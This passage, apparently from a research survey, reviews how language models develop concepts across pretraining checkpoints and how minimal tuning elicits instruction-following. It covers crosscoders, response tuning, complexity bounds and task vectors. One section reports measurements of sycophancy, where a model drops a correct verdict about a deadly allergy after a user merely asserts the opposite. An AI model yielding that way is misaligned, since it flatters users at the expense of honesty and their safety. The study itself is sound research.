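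Other work supports the first phase without using crosscoders. Trott's *How a model got its weights*, a researcher's overview of the field, describes a study by Chang and colleagues of models with about 124 million parameters. Near training step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled simple token frequencies. Later they most resembled the predictions of models that count sequences of two tokens, then three, then four, then five.

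But models learn more than frequencies in the first phase. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next verb should be "are" rather than "is". By step 512, a linear probe on the last hidden state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, even for nouns absent from the probe's training set, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Similarly, the output vectors for words in Pythia-160M became organized into categories such as animals mostly between steps 128 and 1,000, before or just as Ge's features begin to form.

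The two findings are compatible, since a probe can combine weak information from the whole vector, while a crosscoder keeps only directions that improve its reconstruction enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty. The studies also examined different layers. Step 1,000 is therefore probably when sparse features start to organize the middle layers, rather than when the network acquires its first concepts.

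He and colleagues trace the delay between encoding and answering to the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state $h$ into a score for each token. The score of token $v$ is $h \cdot w_v$, where $w_v$ is the token's row in the matrix. If a later checkpoint has the hidden state $h'$ and the row $w'_v$, the score has changed by

$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

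The first term is zero if the hidden state has stayed the same, and the second is zero if the readout has.

A model can therefore start giving the right answer because its hidden state has improved, its readout has improved, or both. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganizes between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the model's outputs caught up sooner with what probes could decode, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. The point in training at which a model first answers correctly can thus depend on a setting that has little effect on the finished model.

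### From word pieces to grammar

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured how much each feature mattered for choosing the right verb form. They studied three models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM) and fitted most crosscoders to three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints around jumps in accuracy or shifts in the activations. For example, Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

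For a sentence $x$, they defined the model's error as $m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{right verb})$. A feature's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, is the increase in $m$ when the experimenter sets the feature to zero. To compare checkpoints, they gave each one its share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(c)} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(c)}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(c')}|}$$

The following features from Pythia illustrate the trend:

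| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Importance shifted from detectors for word pieces and individual words to detectors for grammatical classes. This shift continued after accuracy levelled off at 4 billion tokens. Two checkpoints can therefore score equally well on a test while relying on partly different features, and studying behaviour alone would not reveal the difference.

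The evidence has two weaknesses. The team named the features by hand from the texts that activated them most, which they acknowledge is subjective. They also estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. Such estimates usually agree well with the results of actually removing features, but they do not guarantee a causal effect.

### Concepts shared between languages

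In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues saw language-specific features merge into shared ones. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature that detected main verbs only in English, and its few multilingual features were mostly for punctuation. By 55 billion tokens, it had features shared across languages, such as one for bosses that was active on "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". But the overlap between the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose by the time the model had seen 341 billion. Even then, most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

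Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, reached a different conclusion using activation patching on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, they averaged the model's activations for "mill" from two translations, Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and copied the average into a run in which the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the copied activations must carry the concept without determining the output language.

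Across 256 pairs of nouns, such patches usually produced the intended word at least as often as asking for its translation directly, even early in pretraining. Patching in activations from English alone did not consistently work earlier than patching in activations averaged across other languages. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concepts do not form much earlier than shared ones.

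Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of concepts, since nouns have close equivalents in other languages and rules of agreement often do not. Checkpoint timing may also contribute. EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints span 4 trillion tokens, an average of more than 150 billion tokens apart, so a brief language-specific stage could have ended before the first. Some of the improvement from patching comes from resolving ambiguity, not from better translation. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging over other languages removes the second meaning.

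### The order in which abilities appear

Feature studies cover few models because crosscoders take a lot of compute to train. Behavioural tests take less, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used them in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* to test whether different models learn tasks in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, using models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as having "emerged" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

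Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders) that averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changing letter case, then changing word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step problems. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the component tasks it combines. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3, all of which involved picking out the first letter of a word, it emerged before both. Models therefore do not always need to learn the component tasks first, and some of these may be harder for a network than the composite.

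The agreement between models depends on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated emergence to the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. They argue that a fixed threshold better captures when a computation starts to work, since a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still being bad at the task. But they also placed every task that a model never mastered at the end of its list, so part of the agreement reflects which tasks are hard rather than the order in which models learned them. The slow readout is a smaller problem here because in Pythia it mostly catches up within the first few billion tokens, which is less than the gap between checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B's readout develops more gradually, so the problem could last longer there.

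Liu and colleagues also predicted learning curves from the model's internal activity. For each task they computed a function vector, an average of activations that represents the task. They then estimated the accuracy of a held-out composite task $c$ at step $t$ from the curves $a_j(t)$ of the other tasks:

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j(t), \qquad w_c = k_c^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$K$ contains the similarity between the vectors of each pair of known tasks, and $k_c$ contains the similarity between each known task's vector and that of the held-out task. The weights are the same at every step, so the method assumes that tasks with similar vectors have similar histories. For 26 composite tasks, the average $R^2$ ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across models. Using only simple tasks to make the predictions raised the average error by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks thus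 seem to share a delay that their parts do not explain, perhaps because chaining operations is a separate skill. The method can reconstruct past learning but cannot forecast a new ability, because a function vector comes only from prompts that the model already answers correctly.

### Artefacts and causes

When a feature appears or disappears in a crosscoder, the network may not have gained or lost a concept. Ge and colleagues found several features that responded to repeated text, each active for only one stretch of training. Only one of these features was active at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total over the whole run grew from three in the smallest dictionary to eight in the largest. The network probably kept refining one concept, while the larger dictionary split that concept's history among more features.

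The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of Pythia-1B and classed 24% of the crosscoder's features as appearing early and later decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share dropped to 0.02%. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report a related problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. When they compared different models, the features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many unrelated texts and hard to interpret. Claims about features that last through many checkpoints are therefore safer than claims about short-lived features.

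Most of the detailed evidence also comes from small, old models. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as Olmo 3 in pretraining, and its data had a different composition. The implicit ordering that Liu and colleagues found extends to newer model families, but nobody has shown that the step-1,000 turning point marks the same stage in a current frontier model.

The largest gap in this evidence is that timing doesn't establish cause. If a feature and an ability appear together, one may produce the other, or something else may produce both. Ge and colleagues tested for a causal link in Pythia-160M. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted subject-verb agreement and the completion of repeated sequences, while keeping only a few dozen largely preserved both abilities. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns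 formed before features marking the end of the intervening phrase.

A third task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features again damaged performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it, perhaps because the task needs many interacting parts.

Trott describes a similar test of how models learn which sense of "lamb" is meant in a phrase like "marinated lamb". The ability began to develop near training step 1,000. In the smallest Pythia model, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) began to focus on the word "marinated" at the same time. Disabling these heads impaired the ability at later checkpoints but had no effect before it emerged, which is consistent with the heads contributing to it. The impairment was smaller in larger models because other heads had similar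 functions.

The effect of disabling a component can reverse with model size. Tran, in *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, studied heads that bind the words of technical terms such as "screen reader". Disabling them lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a model with 160 million parameters and raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. A component that a small model needs may no longer be useful in a larger one, and researchers can distinguish these cases only by intervening on the component.

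### When task and instruction concepts form

The clearest evidence about task concepts comes from prompts that demonstrate a task without naming it. Most of the simple tasks in Liu's study used such prompts, so the model had to infer from examples whether to copy, capitalize or translate. One task dominates early in training. EuroLLM copied words reliably by its second checkpoint, but at that stage it often copied them even when the examples showed translations. It started following the examples later in training.

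The mechanism for inferring a task may develop from the mechanism for copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, report that many of the heads that carry function vectors behaved as induction heads earlier in training. They suggest that induction provides a foundation for the more sophisticated function-vector mechanism, but leave open why the network would need to learn induction first.

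Much less is known about instructions given in words. None of these studies followed a direction for "this is a request" through pretraining. The nearest evidence concerns sycophancy, or yielding to a user who offers no new evidence, which depends on treating the user's words as something to respond to. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured it at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, in 30 lines of models.

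In one of Huang and Cai's items, the user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and asks whether this was wrong. The experimenters write the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either expresses confidence in the opposite verdict or makes a neutral remark. The experimenters measure how much more often the model abandons its first verdict after the opinion than after the remark.

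The timing differed between models. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra rate of abandonment rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just as mid-training introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B changed little before supervised fine-tuning, which raised the rate from 0.10 to 0.27, even though its pretraining data also included instruction-style text. Exposure to such text therefore doesn't by itself determine when the behavior appears, and the text's amount, form or position in training may matter.

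During the 2,000 steps of Olmo 3's jump, the model's tendency to agree hardly changed when the user stated an opinion before the assistant had answered. The model was already sensitive to what the user thought, and the new data mainly made it more willing to give up an earlier answer.

An average tendency can also form well before its details do. In these three models, no pretraining checkpoint predicted much about which questions the released assistant would yield on, beyond what could be predicted from its answers without pressure. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues, whom Huang and Cai cite, traced directions for personality traits, including sycophancy, through the pretraining of Olmo 3 and Apertus, and found that directions from early checkpoints could still steer the post-trained models. This does not show that the assistant relies on those directions when nobody intervenes.

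## Tuning experiments: how little training produces instruction-following

Tuning experiments test how little further training can turn a base model into an assistant, whereas checkpoint studies track a model during pretraining. If a base model starts answering requests after very little further training, whatever that training did not supply must have come from pretraining.

Researchers have repeatedly lowered their estimates of how much training instruction-following requires. Around 2022, FLAN and T0 converted many existing language-processing tasks into instructions and fine-tuned models on the mixture. InstructGPT used requests from real users and added human preference rankings. In 2023, a Stanford group trained a surprisingly capable assistant on 52,000 instruction-response pairs. Zhou and colleagues then used only about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs to train LIMA, and proposed the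 superficial alignment hypothesis. Lin and colleagues (2024) did no fine-tuning and instead gave a base model a carefully written prompt with a few example exchanges. Kung and Peng (2023) studied what the instructions contribute. When they removed the task descriptions from their training data, performance fell less than expected, and even misleading descriptions gave similar results. However, their tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so the finding might not apply to open-ended requests.

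### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues studied the open-ended case. Ordinary instruction tuning applies SFT to pairs of instructions and responses. Their variant, response tuning, keeps the loss and the responses but replaces every instruction with an empty string. A training example might be a blank user turn followed by advice on learning a language. The model learns the general distribution of responses, $p(y)$, but gets no direct information about which response belongs to which instruction, $p(y \mid x)$.

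They applied this to LIMA's 1,030 examples, using Llama-2-7B and an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two responses to an instruction is better, with a correction for length. Every comparison was against the same base model tuned on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Hewitt's group also tuned models on single tasks and built one system with hand-written rules and no training. The table gives averages over five runs.

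| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not tested |

A win rate of 23% does not mean the model followed 23% of its instructions. According to Hewitt and colleagues, typical base-model output scores in the low single digits, and models that respond reasonably usually score above 10%. By that standard, every change except chess produced some instruction-following.

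Response tuning came close to full instruction tuning but never matched it, so pairing instructions with responses does teach the model something. Response tuning might work because some responses begin by restating the question, which would put the instruction back into the data. GPT-4 flagged 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement. After response tuning on the revised data, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

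### Ranking the right response first

If the training data did not link instructions to responses, the base model must have brought the link with it. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this by drawing two pairs at random, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, and checking whether the model gives the instruction's own response a higher probability than the other one:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

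A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking for Llama-2-7B, which passed 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after, or for OLMo, which passed 74.5% before and 74.3% after.

A base model can rank responses correctly and still not produce any, because it gives other continuations a much higher probability. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model assigns 0.2% of its probability to suitable recipes, 0.0001% to poems, and the rest to further requests and other web text. If response tuning multiplies the weight of everything that resembles a response by 1,000, recipes rise to about 67% and poems to 0.03%. The model now usually answers with a recipe, even though tuning raised the weight of recipes and poems by the same factor.

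The ranking test has two weaknesses. First, it compares the probabilities of whole responses, and longer texts are nearly always less probable, so it may understate the model's ability. For example, a correct response of 200 tokens with a probability of 1/2 each would rank below an irrelevant one of 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10 each. Second, a model could often pass by matching topics, since a text about mascarpone is more likely after the word "tiramisu" whether or not that word is part of an instruction. The result shows that base models connect instructions with suitable responses, but not that they represent instructions as a distinct kind of text.

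### Poems, recipes and chess

Response tuning still shows the model a broad sample of good answers, whereas the single-task experiments train each model on only one kind. Besides the 571 poems, Hewitt and colleagues used 374 requests for Python code, 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 recipes and 1,000 chess games, each with its matching input. They expected that these models might write poems or solve sums whatever the request, or break down. Most instead answered ordinary questions normally.

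The training data did leave traces in the answers. The recipe-tuned model began an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did. The mathematics-tuned model ended most of its answers, on any subject, with four hash signs and a number, which is how the dataset marks a final result. But it used the dataset's full style, with worked calculations in a special notation, only when the request closely resembled a mathematics problem.

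Training on chess games was the exception. The inputs were the two players' ratings, and the outputs were lists of moves. The trained model responded to almost everything with a chess game, including the question about the states. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because openings are so predictable. Most games in the data start with one of very few moves, so a model can lower its loss by making those moves the likely start of any response. After "1. e4", the most natural continuation is the rest of a game. Poems begin in too many different ways for this to happen.

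The chess result rules out the simplest explanation of the other experiments, that any fine-tuning in a chat format will turn a base model into an assistant. Training can also override the link between instructions and responses. However, the chess data also differed from the rest in that its prompts were pairs of ratings, which are hardly instructions in English. An experiment with requests such as "Show me a game between two club players" would help show whether that difference explains the result.

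### Three rules in place of training

If such different datasets produce the same behaviour, the change they have in common may be simple. Lin and colleagues found that the base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response anyway. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this overlap alone does not make the change simple. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the other 5% could still be very hard.

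They therefore wrote the change by hand. Their system multiplies the base model's probability for each next token $w$ by a probability from a small set of rules, where $x$ is the text so far:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) \propto e^{r(w,x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $r$ is the total score that the rules give the token. One rule raises the score of the end marker by 0.06 for every token written, which multiplies the relative odds of ending the response by about 400 after 100 tokens. Another subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already used in the response, which cuts its relative odds to about a fifth. The third rule makes fixed changes to the scores of 15 tokens. For example, it lowers the score of "I", because the base model often used that word to begin a mistaken refusal,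 and slightly raises the scores of line breaks and exclamation marks.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best single-task model. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about endings, to 14.3% without the penalty on repetition and to 16.3% without the fixed changes.

The rules depend only on the response so far, not on the instruction, so whatever makes an answer fit its question must come from the base model. The experiment is therefore some of the clearest evidence for the elicitation account of post-training, at least for simple requests. But the answers were of modest quality. Hewitt and colleagues printed three samples and considered only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. They also adjusted the rules by hand on a set of test instructions, so some of the information came from people who already knew what a good response looks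 like.

### What pairing adds

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim tested response tuning independently, with newer models and human raters. They tuned four base models on the responses from LIMA and two larger datasets. Three students judged the answers to 805 instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on the largest dataset, the students found 97% of answers acceptable after response tuning and 99% after instruction tuning. With LIMA, the figures were 87% and 93%. The students accepted about 5% of the untuned model's answers.

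The remaining gap was widest for detailed requirements. One test instruction was to write exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The instruction-tuned model did this, while the response-tuned one put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. On a benchmark that breaks instructions into such requirements, the instruction-tuned Llama model met 77% and the response-tuned one 69%. A base model can thus link a request to the right kind of answer, but training on instruction-response pairs makes it follow the request's details more closely.

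An and colleagues also mixed refusals of harmful requests into the responses, again without the requests. The resulting models refused many harmful requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on pairs, though they needed more examples. They did not refuse harmless requests with similar wording noticeably more often than the pair-trained models did. Since the data never showed which requests to refuse, the models must have relied on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that they had already learned. However, some information about the requests was present in the refusals. For example, one refusal declined to assist with "violent or harmful actions towards animals", which describes the request it answers. A stricter test would use refusals that give no reasons.

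The same group also removed the instructions from Lin's prompt but kept the sample responses. The base models did about as well as with the full prompt. This is weaker evidence than the tuning results because the shortened prompt still explained that users' queries would appear under one heading and the assistant's responses under another.

The most extreme version used text that was never a response to anything. An and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 excerpts from news articles, which GPT-4o had first rewritten in a friendly, conversational style suited to an assistant. The tuned model gave short but generally appropriate answers to questions such as how bees make honey. GPT-4 rated the answers 3.24 out of 5 overall on average, with a low mark for depth.

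### Chat transcripts in the pretraining data

The main objection to these experiments is that the pretraining data may already have contained chat transcripts, in which case response tuning might only revive an earlier round of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues controlled for this by using OLMo, whose developers say they didn't intentionally include instruction data, and got similar results. But transcripts posted on the web could still have ended up in the data by accident. An and colleagues relied on the same assurance when they repeated part of their study with OLMo. Their response-tuned model won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart and refused 68% of harmful requests, while the counterpart refused 97%. They also argue that the pretraining data can't have contained much text in the experiment's chat format, because the untuned models would then have answered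 properly. Transcripts in other formats could still have taught the models how assistants behave, though.

An and colleagues suggest that base models learn how responses relate to instructions from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange. If they are right, this would support the elicitation account, because people wrote those pages for one another. The objection applies only to text that chatbots wrote or that developers wrote to train chatbots.

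Models trained only on old text offer a cleaner test because that text contains no conversations with chatbots. The best known is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They first fine-tuned it on instruction-response pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they applied a form of DPO in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's responses, and the average rating for instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

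Talkie is a compromised test of the objection because a modern assistant helped to shape its behaviour in the last two steps. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists, like a web article. The pretraining data also accidentally included some later text, and the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Despite this help, it was still a limited assistant. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the tuned version did poorly on fill-in-the-blank questions but better than GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context.

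Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, kept modern influence out of the responses used for tuning. Their 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, learned from English text published between 1700 and 1913. They tuned it on a historical counterpart to LIMA with 1,030 examples. A response could contain only words from its historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote instructions to fit the responses, and human reviewers checked them for knowledge from after 1913.

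They asked the model about 576 historical events from before its cutoff, both before and after tuning. A judge counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information to what the question already contained. Tuning on 1,030 examples raised the share of correct answers from 6.1% to 20.5%. Tuning on 287,860 pairs raised it to 20.3%, so the extra data didn't help by this measure. When the judge also required the right year, the scores were 0.9% for the base model, 3.6% for the version tuned on 1,030 examples and 6.2% for the version tuned on 287,860 pairs.

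Tuning on about a thousand examples therefore helped a model answer questions even though its original training data almost certainly contained no chatbot transcripts. This isn't completely certain because some later text also leaked into TypewriterLM's data. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume in a mineral resources series that began in 1882. A leak of this kind is unlikely to include chat logs.

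The result does not rule out a weaker form of the objection. TypewriterLM's answers were poor by modern standards, and Luo and colleagues did not test the untuned model on general instructions. On such instructions, the version tuned on 1,030 examples did about as well as another historical model whose developers had used free-form responses from a modern model, but significantly worse than talkie. Neither team trained on responses alone. It is therefore unclear whether modern base models are easier to tune because they were trained on chat transcripts or simply because they were trained on more and cleaner text. talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, also offers a model of the same design trained on modern web text. Tuning this model and talkie on the same thousand examples would show how much the modern data contribute.

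### Measuring how much tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use their definition by program length to measure all forms of tuning and prompting on one scale, in bits. In their framework, a task $T$ consists of a distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Let $P_\theta$ be a program $P$ that can use a model's weights $\theta$. The complexity of reaching score $\delta$ with the help of that model is the length of the shortest program that does so:

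$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The weights don't count toward the program's length, but everything else the task requires does, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. A low $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ means that the model already contains most of what the task needs. The model's full contribution is $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, which is how much shorter the program is with the model than without it. Nobody can measure this difference, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without the model.

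The conditional complexity isn't computable either, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on it. Each program in the study is a short Python script plus stored data. The model itself compresses the text in that data, so a token to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the model gives every token of a 100-token example a probability of 1/2, storing the example takes 100 bits. At 1/16, it takes 400. Examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway therefore take fewer bits to store than surprising ones.

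Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted three base models using prompts, training on small sets of examples, and small additions to the weights. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An adaptation program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, and the script for a program of that type takes up 3,704 bits. If this one did too, only about 650 bits described the task. With a program of 151 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4%.

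Other tasks gave similar results. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The models reached their best scores with slightly more than 1.25 megabytes on IFEval, which tests instructions that code can check, such as "do not use commas". For comparison, Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 24 terabytes.

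A 650-bit program is far too short to encode arithmetic, let alone English, so whatever the large Olmo model uses to solve these problems must already be in its weights. Adapting randomly initialized networks confirmed that pretraining matters. The best program for a random Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems, while the best for the pretrained model solved 67.6%. On IFEval, the random network reached 26.6%, presumably because meaningless text can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas. Part of any IFEval score therefore has little to do with understanding instructions.

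Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. They needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to get their best mathematics score from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, and about 3 megabytes for their best IFEval score. For SmolLM3 on mathematics, they needed 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought almost no further improvement on either task. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to achieve it.

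The drop from gigabytes to a kilobyte is less dramatic than it sounds. At 16 bits per parameter, SmolLM3's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, so the longest program essentially stored the whole retrained model. A shorter program could store the compressed training data and repeat the training. The largest dataset in the paper is about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, less than 4 megabytes, so the true complexity is probably far below the gigabyte figure. The megabyte figures for Olmo 3 are a better guide to the size of the effect.

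Two other details make it hard to attribute the whole drop to post-training. The post-training data for both models included training material for the two tasks, so the final models had in effect already received the training that the programs were meant to provide. They had also been through mid-training, which came after the pretrained checkpoints and covered 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. Mid-training and post-training may also explain why SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% with the pretrained version to 82.8% with the final one.

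### What more examples add

In the experiments so far, researchers looked for the least training that works. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, studied what happens when training continues. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that require several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

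$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under such a law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. With $b = 5$, for instance, a model that scored 30% after 100 examples would score about 48% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. The law can only be approximate, since another tenfold increase would put the score above 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes nearly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. The researchers infer that post-training improves reasoning as well as style, and that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

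Their most useful result for judging the other studies compares two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version less than 1% of the time. Such a judge can prefer answers written in the style of an assistant even when they are wrong. Hewitt and colleagues used a similar judge, so their win rates are better evidence that a model responds like an assistant than that it responds correctly.

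The mathematics result is less clearly a case of new learning. In tests by An and colleagues, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the same model, solved 55.7% of GSM8K when its prompt contained eight worked examples, which is more than Raghavendra and colleagues obtained from 1,000 training examples. The set-ups differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the improvement with more data could come from better access to an ability the base model already had. To show that tuning had taught new reasoning, the tuned model would have to outperform the base model using the best prompt anyone could find for it.

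Fine-tuning can add facts that pretraining did not supply, which contradicts the strictest reading of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its training cutoff. They asked it questions that required one more step of reasoning, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%. For a version they had first trained in multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%.

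They also claim that the reasoning training made the model better at absorbing new facts. The evidence for this is weak when the facts came from fine-tuning, which raised accuracy by 25 points without the reasoning training and 28 points with it. Putting the relevant event in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 22 points without the reasoning training and 44 points with it. The reasoning training seems to have improved how the model used information in its prompt more than how it stored information in its weights.

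Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about words. Raghavendra's group takes "the model already has the knowledge" to mean that a few examples should bring performance to its maximum. Under the definition by program length, the claim is always relative to a particular score $\delta$. A program of about half a kilobyte can take a model to 72%, while the last few points may require far more information than anyone has supplied. In the experiments by Vergara-Browne's group, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs did not improve substantially on that. Both groups find large gains from a little data and smaller ones from much more, but they disagree about which of these gains the hypothesis describes.

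Chen and colleagues (2025) also use a different definition, counting knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's output layer is enough to bring it out. By this definition, they found that mathematical knowledge is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to exclude knowledge stored in a less accessible form. Still, if a few hundred bits can unlock an ability that no change to the last layer can, the adaptation must alter how earlier layers process the problem.

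## Interventions inside the model: how an instruction is represented and used

Tuning experiments suggest that a base model can already link many requests to suitable responses, but they don't show how the network does this. To find out, researchers use activation patching. They copy internal activity from the model's run on a prompt that specifies a task into its run on a prompt that doesn't, then check whether the model does the task. The earliest of these experiments specified tasks with examples instead of instructions.

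### Task vectors from examples

A language model can answer "Yellow" when given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector can stand in for the examples. They swapped "Corn" for another word, such as "Plum", and recorded the vector of activity at the final arrow in a middle layer, so that it would contain nothing about corn. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the activity at the arrow with the stored vector. On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or making it plural, models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

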